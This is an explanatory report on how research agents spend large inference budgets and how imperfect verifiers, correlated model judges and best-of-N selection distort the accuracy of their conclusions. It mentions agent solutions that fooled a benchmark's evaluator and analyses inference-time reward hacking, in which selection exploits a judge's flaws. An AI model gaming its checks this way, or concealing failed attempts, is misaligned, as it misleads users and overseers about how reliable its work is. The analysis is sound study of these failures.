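# Research agents with very large inference budgets: keeping their conclusions accurate, calibrated and traceable

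## What a research agent does with more compute, and what is asked of it

A research agent is an AI system that plans an inquiry, carries it out with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reports its conclusions. Google released one, Gemini Deep Research, in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own, Deep Research, in February 2025. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these systems with earlier retrieval software, which fetched documents through a fixed pipeline and answered from the results. A research agent changes its plan as it reads, and it may read a lot. Gemini Deep Research searches hundreds to thousands of web pages. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Most of the effort goes into a loop in which the agent sends a query, reads the results,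 infers what is still missing and sends another query.

That loop has no fixed end point. Developers can let it run for a minute or a week, and they can run a thousand copies at once. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The inference budget is how much of it the user allows, measured in dollars, hours or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Whether a conclusion that cost a thousand dollars is more reliable than one that cost a dollar depends on how the agent spent the money and on what checked the work along the way.

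### Five ways to spend a budget

An agent can use a larger budget to draw more samples, select among them, reason for longer, read more, or run more analyses and experiments.

Sampling is the simplest way to use more compute. The agent makes many independent attempts at the same task, such as a hundred tries at one proof. This is called parallel search. The attempts differ because language models generate text partly at random. Sampling is useful because it raises coverage, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five recorded runs on each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs that an agent does through a computer's command line. At least one of the five runs passed on 86 of the 89 tasks.

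A user needs one answer, though, and not five. Something has to choose, and that something is a verifier: whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. A test suite that runs a program is a verifier, and so is a second language model that marks an essay out of ten. In the notation of *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), the attempts form a set S = {s₁, …, sₖ} and the verifier V returns the final answer s* = V(S). On the Terminal-Bench runs the three selectors that Sun and colleagues compared picked a passing run on 74, about 78 and 80 tasks, so between 6 and 12 correct solutions sat in the pool and went to waste. (Even the 80 is a little generous, since a task counted as a success when a passing run merely tied for first place.)

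Verifiers can use compute too. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes an agent that runs small pilot experiments to judge which research candidates are worth pursuing. Giving it four hours instead of five minutes, 48 times as long, raised the share of correct choices from 78.5% to 84.0%. The developers kept the five-minute version for their full system.

In sequential search, the agent reasons for longer by continuing and revising one attempt, such as a draft proof that it repairs a hundred times. It uses a verifier differently here, to guide the next step and decide when to stop (*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025). An early error can therefore affect more of the later work than in parallel search, where each attempt starts afresh.

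*FS-Researcher* (2026) gave an agent that keeps its notes as files between 3 and 10 research rounds on ten sampled questions. Going from 3 rounds to 10 raised the average number of sources from 21.6 to 38.8 and the cost per question from $6.10 to $12.54. Most of the added sources came between 3 and 5 rounds. With the larger budget, the agent searched more, but the number of full pages it read levelled off.

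Finally, an agent can produce its own evidence. Agents that look for trading signals, for instance, write a formula meant to predict share returns, test it on past prices, revise it and test again. *Auto-Alpha* (2026) describes such a system by its breadth (K separate lines of research) and depth (up to T iterations in each). This gives a nominal budget of K × T iterations, although two iterations may use very different amounts of compute. The particular risk with this use of compute is that past prices guide every revision, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the formula works. *From Search to Research* (2026) stresses that the formula must be tested on other data.

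Real agents mix these uses, which compete under a fixed budget. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) therefore treats deciding where to use the next unit of the budget as harder than deciding how much to use. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, partway through a run, whether continuing still improves quality faster than starting independent attempts.

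### Elicit's statement of the problem

Elicit, a company whose software searches and summarises scientific papers, described the design problem in *ML Research Resident*, an advertisement for a three-month residency in the first quarter of 2025. The company wanted an agent that could use "an unlimited amount of test-time compute while keeping its reasoning transparent and verifiable". Elicit said this is hard because a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, does a fixed amount of computation per token. To think for longer, it must work repeatedly on its own output, and the quality of the work then falls quickly.

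Elicit's proposed remedy starts from a knowledge state, a structured record of what the agent has established so far. For example, a scientific paper might be represented as a set of claims, their supporting evidence and the logical links between them, alongside scratch notes and search trees. The agent applies operators, which are procedures that take the record and return a better one. The resident's task was to design operators that stay stable over 1,000 or more iterations while making real progress, starting with a modest task such as lightly reorganising a paper.

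A target of 1,000 iterations is demanding because small error rates compound. Suppose each iteration has an independent chance p of corrupting the record, and nothing later repairs the damage. The chance that the record survives n iterations intact is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 1,000 iterations, this is about 37% if p is 0.1%, and about 0.004% if p is 1%. An operator that is 99% reliable will therefore almost certainly leave errors in the record at this length unless other operators find and undo its mistakes.

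Elicit also required the improvements to be "epistemically sound". Each step had to leave the knowledge state more useful and still readable by a person, and the gain had to be one a scientist would recognise as understanding, such as separating inference from raw evidence, finding an unstated assumption, or connecting findings across sources. This differs from the usual practice of training machine-learning systems to do whatever raises the score. Suppose a record contains the claim "drug X lowers blood pressure", with two trials attached. An operator that limits the claim because both trials excluded patients over 70 has made a sound improvement. An operator that replaces "two trials" with "a consistent body of research" has made the record less accurate, even though the text may be more persuasive and a careless judge might score it higher.

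The advertisement leaves open who or what decides that a step was an improvement. With thousands of steps a person cannot inspect each one, so the problem of the verifier returns inside the loop. (Elicit's founders have kept to the general approach: in a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, they discuss why legible reasoning may still beat reasoning in a model's internal code.)

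### Would more effort settle more questions?

The optimistic view is that many disputes continue only because nobody has time to resolve them. Goldhaber argues this in *Epistemics at Scale*, drawing on his experience with double crux, a method in which two people search for a fact that would change both their minds. If they disagree on whether a lake is safe for swimming, the presence of crocodiles might be such a fact. He reports that the method rarely works. After an hour, people give up and say that at least they understand each other better. He contrasts that hour with the roughly 750 to 2,100 hours of skilled work needed to prepare a US Supreme Court case (an estimate by Gemini 2.5, a language model). Nobody can put that much work into an ordinary disagreement, but agents acting for each side perhaps could, by reviewing the literature, building very large trees of arguments and looking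 for the points that would settle it.

He also considers a harder case, his own belief in free markets. It rests on perhaps a thousand examples, and refuting any one of them wouldn't change his mind. He hopes that agents could weigh a thousand such examples against a thousand from the other side, but concedes that some disagreements may still be too broad to settle. He is extrapolating and reports no test of this, but he seems right that people leave many answerable questions unanswered for lack of time.

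In the Supreme Court comparison, those hours go into both sides' cases, and one side loses. Two thousand hours of skilled effort can produce an excellent argument for a false conclusion, and a court relies on opposing counsel and judges to catch it. An agent that searches for the argument its verifier rates most highly will find some that rate highly because they are right and others because the verifier misses their flaws, and more search will find more of both. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) gives a reason to expect this problem: it is easier to measure whether an AI system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, and developers can train only on what they can measure. The problem already occurs with ordinary tests. Some solutions in the agent runs that Sun and colleagues examined had fooled the benchmark's official evaluator.

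Goldhaber's argument and the worry can both be right, because the first is about the amount of effort and the second is about its direction. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing how closely the signal guiding the search tracks the truth, and whether it still does after the agent has tried ten thousand candidates against it.

### What a conclusion has to satisfy

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what people may ask of such a system. It defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals of knowledge without sustained human input and whose actions shape the information that others rely on. To deserve trust, the agent needs demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. For a single conclusion, these amount to four requirements.

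The agent's conclusion should be correct. For Marchal and colleagues, this includes distinguishing established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, categories that current models often confuse.

A research agent should be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration also matters during the search, because a verifier that overrates wrong candidates will choose them, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) points out.

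An agent's conclusions should be traceable, so that a reader can follow each claim back to the source, data or step it is based on. If a report gives an unemployment figure, the reader should be able to find the exact table and release the agent took it from. Marchal and colleagues want the agent, besides citing its sources, to explain on request which tools it used, how it vetted its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

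Traceability has limits. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) separates three questions about an item in an agent's records: whether the system has accepted it, whether the stated source wrote it, and whether the evidence behind it meets a set standard. An item can pass all three tests and still be false. An agent's account of its reasoning may also be a plausible story made up afterwards, and Marchal and colleagues warn that the mere presence of an explanation can make readers trust a system too much. Readers need to be able to act on what they find, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) emphasizes their ability to inspect outputs, contest them and adjust how much they defer.

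The last requirement is that the agent be honest about what it did. Marchal and colleagues treat honesty mainly as truthfulness and candour about the limits of one's knowledge. When an agent has a very large budget, honesty must also cover the search itself: how many attempts the agent made, how many failed, and what rule it used to choose the result it reports. These details matter because the same result means something different when it is the best of ten thousand attempts than when it comes from a single one.

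### A budget in practice: the Erdős problems

An example from mathematics shows why this kind of disclosure matters. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI companies have announced solutions to several. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such announcements: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Unless companies also report their failures, nobody can work out a success rate or a cost.

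Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, therefore fixed the conditions in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models tested solved none.

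Epoch AI then kept going with Astra, less systematically, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts the model solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

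The $405 for Problem 1, which dates from 1931, covers only a successful attempt. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The fourteen successful attempts cost about $4,600, some 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest was spent on failures, including 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures that produced nothing. With failures included, each solved problem cost about $44,000, compared with a few hundred dollars if only the successes are counted.

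Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", and two of the five problems were resolved in only one of three attempts. It is hard to tell from these runs how much more, because the budgets, set-ups and number of attempts all varied together. They also disclose that they had metered Astra at another model's prices, so attempts meant to stop at $300 cost between $545 and $572. They recomputed the costs and removed the $405 disproof of problem 1 from the benchmark score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's later release of over 700 proofs.

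Lean's checker rejected proofs that did not hold, so the failed attempts cost money but added no false theorems. Epoch AI expects wrong acceptances to be exceedingly rare, provided that the Lean statement matches the original problem (Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had to write itself). Few other fields have a verifier like that. A forecast, for example, cannot be checked externally when an agent makes it, and *Explore Before Committing* (2026) names forecasting as a setting where selection by verifier is of limited use. Most research agents work with test suites, votes and model judges, all of which sometimes accept a wrong answer.

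## Sampling many answers when the checker makes mistakes

When a verifier can accept wrong answers, each extra attempt raises both the chance that at least one answer is correct and the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. Whether a larger budget helps depends on which chance grows faster.

### Coverage outruns selection

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem from fairly weak open models and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the competitive-programming problems in CodeContests with one sample each, and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Coverage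 often followed a curve of the form exp(αNᵝ), where N is the number of samples and α and β are fitted to each model and task. For several models, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by a similar amount.

MATH, a set of mathematics problems, has no automatic checker to pick out correct samples, so Brown and colleagues tried three substitutes: majority voting, which takes the most common final answer; a reward model, trained to score answers; and a vote weighted by those scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the substitute that improved most raised its accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the same public samples in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and found that majority voting was right on about 43% of problems when coverage was 98%, so on more than half of the problems the samples included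 a correct answer but the vote selected a wrong one.

Voting misses correct answers that are rare. If 2% of the samples are right and 30% share the same wrong answer, the vote picks the wrong answer, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more certain. But the samples often contain the information needed to do better. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems and found over 90% of them sound, so a more careful checker would have sound reasoning to look for.

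### The precision ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the simplest case, a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Take one question, and suppose that each sample is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct sample with probability t, its true-accept rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false-accept rate. The agent draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the agent abstains. Two abbreviations help:

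- a = tp is the chance that a sample is correct and passes.
- s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that a sample passes at all.

The probability of submitting a correct answer is then

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Choosing at random among the accepted samples is the same as shuffling all the samples and submitting the first one that passes. Each sample fails the check with probability 1 − s, and all N fail with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so the agent has an answer to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. That answer is correct with probability a/s, the share of passing samples that are correct, however many samples failed before it. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the formula.

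The number of samples appears only in the second factor, which can't exceed 1, so the chance of success stays below a/s, the precision ceiling, however large the budget. Expressed as odds, the ceiling is (p/(1 − p)) × (t/f), where p/(1 − p) is the odds that a raw sample is right and t/f is the verifier's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

Suppose a verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and the model solves one question in 20% of attempts and another in 1%.

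| Solve rate p | Samples | Coverage | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 67% | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 99% | 69% | 31% | under 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 18% | 7% | 82% | 10% |

On the easier question, accuracy has a ceiling of about 69%, and twenty samples reach it. On the harder one, the ceiling is about 8%. There, an agent with one sample usually reports that it has found nothing, which is the honest outcome. With twenty samples it nearly always submits an answer, and eleven out of twelve of those answers are wrong, so the extra compute mostly replaces abstentions with errors.

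To raise the ceiling to 90%, the false-accept rate would have to fall to 2.5% on the easier question and to 0.1% on the harder one. A verifier that is good enough for routine questions can therefore be useless on the questions for which anyone would want a large budget. (Small budgets are safer. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can reduce success by at most N × f, so with f at 0.1%, twenty samples lose at most two percentage points compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer.)

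Some verifiers in use have an f well above 0.1. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, with answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. False rejections are also common. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the official tests failed solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. False rejections do less damage because the agent can usually draw another correct sample, whereas it can't distinguish a wrong answer that has passed from a right one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses different mathematics but also derives a sampling method's shortfall from the generator's coverage and the verifier's errors.

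### Attempts that fail together

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using it with a success rate averaged over questions gives results that are far too optimistic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. Ten tries give 61% coverage, compared with the 96% they would give if every problem were equally hard. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and it solves many of the others so often that further tries add little.

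Adding a second model helps only a little, because it tends to fail on the same problems as the first. Across the 128 MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B correlate at 0.80, and each model succeeds less than 5% of the time on the same 38 problems. Mixing the two would gain about 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6. Whole agents also share failures. In SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the software benchmark, 26 of the 500 issues were solved by none of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

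Judges share blind spots as well. Of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers in Iyengar's data, a third got past at least six of the eight judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on how much independent evidence such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

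k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/φ, about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, even with access to the correct labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

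Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7% of the gap (14% with a finer measure of difficulty), even though he deliberately included many items on which people disagree. A different task, choosing the better of two responses, gave an effective panel of 2.0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat larger effective panel of 3.51 for another group of ten judges. Variety helped a little there, as errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. However, no change of model family, prompt style or seed removed the shared errors. An agent that treats agreement among ten such reviewers as ten pieces of evidence overstates its case about threefold.

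### When another judge lowers precision

Weak evidence is still evidence, so one might expect extra judges to be wasteful at worst. They can do harm. Suppose the agent asks k judges about each candidate and follows the majority, and call the resulting true- and false-accept rates Tₖ and Fₖ. The precision ceiling becomes pTₖ / (pTₖ + (1 − p)Fₖ). Iyengar shows that it drops below the ceiling for a single judge exactly when

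Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

Majority voting amplifies whatever most judges already believe. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are plausible and have a 75% chance of convincing each judge, while the other 40% have a 5% chance. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts all the plausible ones and no others, or 60%. If 90% of correct answers convince every judge and the rest convince none, a single judge and the panel both accept 90% of correct answers. When 40% of sampled answers are correct (p = 0.4), the ceiling on accuracy therefore falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

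A large panel can still raise the ceiling even if it accepts more wrong answers. Suppose the wrong answers stay the same, but every correct answer has a 0.6 probability of convincing each judge. The large panel then accepts all correct answers, whereas one judge accepts 60% of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Both patterns occur in practice. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised acceptances of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by 2.6%, so the condition for harm held. However, the success rate Iyengar measured changed only slightly, by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised correct ones by 7%, which added 4.8 percentage points of success at 64 samples. Testing extra judge calls on only one of these benchmarks would have led to the wrong conclusion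 about the other.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

So far an abstention and a wrong answer have counted equally as failures. For most users a wrong answer is much worse, because one that has passed a check may go straight into a product or a paper. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) scored the two differently in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their models wrote short Python functions for the HumanEval benchmark. The benchmark's original tests served as the verifier, and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite was treated as the ground truth. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points and an abstention scored 0, with no deduction for computation.

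With a penalty of 4, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. With a penalty of 10, a theoretical model using error rates measured on HumanEval+ gave a best number of zero for almost all the language models tested, meaning the user would do better not to ask them at all.

With a penalty of c for a wrong answer, submitting an accepted answer raises the expected score only if the answer is correct with probability above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 80% for a penalty of 4 and 91% for a penalty of 10. Few of these models reached 91% with such limited tests.

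If the agent knew a question's solve rate, either every sample would have positive value or none would. The best number of samples is small and finite because the agent doesn't know which questions are hard. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B as solving 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones, where 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first try is then correct 84% of the time. If the first try fails, the task is probably hard, so a program that passes on the second try is correct only 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third try is correct 42% of the time.

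So "the code passed all tests" is decent evidence that the code is correct if it passed on the first attempt, but poor evidence if two earlier attempts failed. The user can tell which happened only if the agent discloses its failed attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also conclude that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by sampling, whatever the budget, if the strong model's single answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers. Their experiments used 2024 models on small exercises with sparse tests, so they don't justify applying the figure of zero to a current system with a good test suite. The break-even rule still applies to such a system because it depends only on precision and the penalty.

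Stronger models improve precision, but their mistakes are harder for the verifier to catch. Iyengar looked at 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report more false positives from weaker models, but they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. A strong model writes few wrong programs, so its passing programs can be more reliable overall even if a larger share of its wrong ones pass. A false-accept rate measured on last year's model may therefore not hold for this year's.

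### Dividing the budget

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when an agent divides attempts among many questions, an extra attempt helps most on questions of middling difficulty. If each attempt has probability p of solving a question and k attempts are already allocated to it, one more raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p)ᵏ. This gain is small for easy questions, which the earlier attempts will probably solve, and for questions the model almost never solves. A common rule instead gives the hardest questions the most attempts. On problem sets that the model mostly failed, the best rule of this kind that Bae tested captured at most 13% of the available gain, even with the true solve rates.

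Knowing which problems are hopeless helps a great deal if the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. Using a related model's past results on the same problems, Bae raised the share of MATH problems solved by Pythia-1.4B, a small and old model, from 14% to 27%, with a perfect verifier and an average of 16 attempts per problem. At a false-accept rate of 2% the gain shrank by about 40%, and at 5% it almost disappeared. A hopeless problem that gets 16 attempts at a 5% false-accept rate has a 56% chance of ending with an accepted wrong answer. Most such problems therefore soon stop receiving attempts anyway, which leaves few attempts to reallocate. By contrast, a verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers left the gain intact.

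Making the verifier stricter can also make it reject most correct answers. When Bae set several reward models to accept only 1% of wrong answers on hard problems, they accepted only 2% to 15% of the correct ones. At a looser setting, which accepted 5% of wrong answers, and with two attempts per question on average, the two reward models he ran on hard GPQA questions accepted eight to ten wrong answers for every correct one.

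Iyengar proposes a planner called SPLIT, which chooses how to divide a budget between models, samples and checks. The user first runs a pilot on tasks with known answers, drawing perhaps 32 samples per task and recording which ones the verifier accepts. From these results, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies across tasks, how strongly the models' failures are correlated, how often the verifier errs, and how likely repeated checks are to make the same error. It then computes the expected success of every combination within the budget and picks the one with the highest.

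Iyengar tested SPLIT by fitting it on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring its choice on the other half. Regret is how far, in percentage points, a choice falls short of the best one in hindsight.

| Setting | SPLIT's regret | Regret of fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | always use the strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | always use the strongest model: 0.94 |
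| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | one judge call: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | one judge call: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, model judge | 0.33 | fixed acceptance threshold: 2.62 |

Across all settings, SPLIT's regret ranged from 0.02 to about 0.8 points, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The largest losses overstate SPLIT's advantage a little. "Always use the strongest model" did badly on MATH mainly because the smallest budgets didn't cover a single sample from that model, so the rule submitted nothing, where a sensible person would have made an exception. The software result is more informative. With only one attempt, filtering through the judge reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good patches and the agent had no replacement. SPLIT skipped the judge in that case and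 became stricter as the number of attempts grew.

SPLIT chooses well among options even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH its worst forecast was off by 11 points on average, but an error that affects all the options equally doesn't change which is best. Its forecasts clearly beat a simple power-law curve fitted to the pilot when a simulated verifier caps success, with an error of 1.9 points against 7.6. They are worse than the curve's for plain coverage (3.3 points against 2.6) and when the agent submits the highest-scoring candidate (3.3 against 1.6), though that way of selecting has its own problems. Some fixed rules also do slightly better than SPLIT when they happen to suit the prices. The regrets in the table are for the version of SPLIT that suited each setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the judge was equally reliable on every task had a regret of 2.36, and letting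 the software choose between the two versions gave a regret of 0.56.

The pilot also needs tasks with known answers that resemble the research agent's real tasks, and for an open research question those may not exist. A pilot run on older agents may also fail to predict how newer ones perform. When Iyengar predicted the coverage of newer software agents from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method's predictions were badly wrong.

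SPLIT also maximises correct submissions and treats abstentions and errors as equal failures. For the question with a solve rate of 0.01, it would select twenty samples over one, because correct submissions rise from about 1% to 7%. The same formula gives the expected number of wrong submissions, so a user can fix this by subtracting a penalty for each one. On that question, the best number of samples falls to zero once the penalty reaches a tenth of the value of a correct answer.

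## Choosing the best-scoring result: why the winner is overrated

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. For example, a judge model rates a hypothesis out of ten, or a backtest calculates what a trading rule would have earned. An agent with a large budget can produce N candidates and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. The score is a proxy for the quality the user cares about, and it contains some error. The winner of a large pool is usually better than the average candidate, but not as good as its score suggests.

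### How much the winner overstates

Suppose a candidate's true quality q and the judge's error e are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The agent has only the score s = q + e, which has a variance of 2 and so a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Multiplying these by 1.41 gives the winner's average score, which is about 2.2 with 10 candidates and 4.6 with 1,000.

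Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The winner of 10 candidates therefore has a true quality of about 1.1, and the winner of 1,000 about 2.3. The larger search found a better candidate, but the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality also doubled, from about 1.1 to 2.3.

If quality has mean μ and variance σ_q², and the error has mean 0 and variance σ_e², the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

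μ + [σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)] × (s − μ).

This correction is called shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. In the example, the fraction in square brackets is one half. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula because a large pool affects the estimate only by raising the top score. The judge's quality matters a great deal. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the winner of 1,000 scores 7.2 but is worth only 1.4. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 120 candidates are enough to find one worth 2.3.

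*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate still averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the simulated figures, but the corrected figures still show a smaller overestimate when the options' true values are further apart.

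They recommend Bayesian adjustments like the one above. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that a paper published a year later also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the whole set of candidates to help estimate the average and spread that the formula needs.

The error variance is harder to estimate. Scoring each candidate twice with the same judge reveals only the random part of the error, because a judge that overrates confident prose will do so both times. A safer way to estimate the winner's value is to score it again with a judge whose errors are independent of the first judge's. In the example, the second score for the winner of 1,000 candidates would average 2.3, its true value.

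When the judge is equally unreliable on every candidate, shrinkage changes the value the agent should report but not the ranking. When the judge's reliability varies between candidates, shrinkage can also change the winner. Suppose candidate A scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1, and candidate B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. With the same standard normal distribution of quality, A's expected quality is 1.5 and B's is 2.0, so the agent should choose B.

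### When a larger pool makes the winner worse

So far, true quality has kept rising with the number of candidates. That depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes huge errors extremely rare. Now suppose one candidate in a thousand contains something that makes the judge give it 10 points whatever its quality, and that these candidates are of average quality, zero. Everything else stays the same.

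| Candidates | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with rare flaw | Quality, with rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A pool of 10 almost never includes one of these candidates, while a pool of 10,000 almost always does. The quality of the top-scoring candidate peaks at a pool size of about 130 and then falls to that of a random pick, even as its score keeps improving. Choosing by score can therefore give the agent a worse answer when its budget is larger. With an accept-or-reject verifier, the share of accepted answers that are correct has a ceiling, but on a given question it doesn't fall as the pool grows.

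When scoring errors have a heavier tail than quality, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme merit, a very high score usually comes from a large error on a fairly ordinary candidate. This can happen without a single spectacular flaw. An agent that revises its work in response to scores can make the problem worse, because it may steer towards the judge's weaknesses instead of coming across them by chance.

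Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways in which true quality can respond as selection becomes stronger:

- It keeps improving.
- It improves at first and then declines, which they call reward hacking.
- It declines at first and then improves.
- It declines from the start.

In the second case, the hacking threshold is the point where quality peaks, which is about 130 candidates in the example with the rare flaw.

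They present a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. If a candidate at percentile u of the judge's scores is worth u − 1.78u² + 0.92u³, its worth rises, falls and rises again as u goes from 0 to 1. Best-of-N then averages 0.137 with one candidate, 0.145 with two, 0.133 with ten and 0.138 with a hundred, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-N, the theorem holds when quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. This may be common in practice, but a developer would have to check.

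Their method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, starts from a set of candidates that have both a proxy score and a trusted score. Let r(u) be the average trusted score at percentile u. The winner of n candidates lies at percentile u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its average quality is the integral of r(u)nuⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

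and HedgeTune solves this for n. The developer needs the trusted scores only once, for calibration. If the agent's later tasks differ from the calibration tasks, however, the threshold may differ too.

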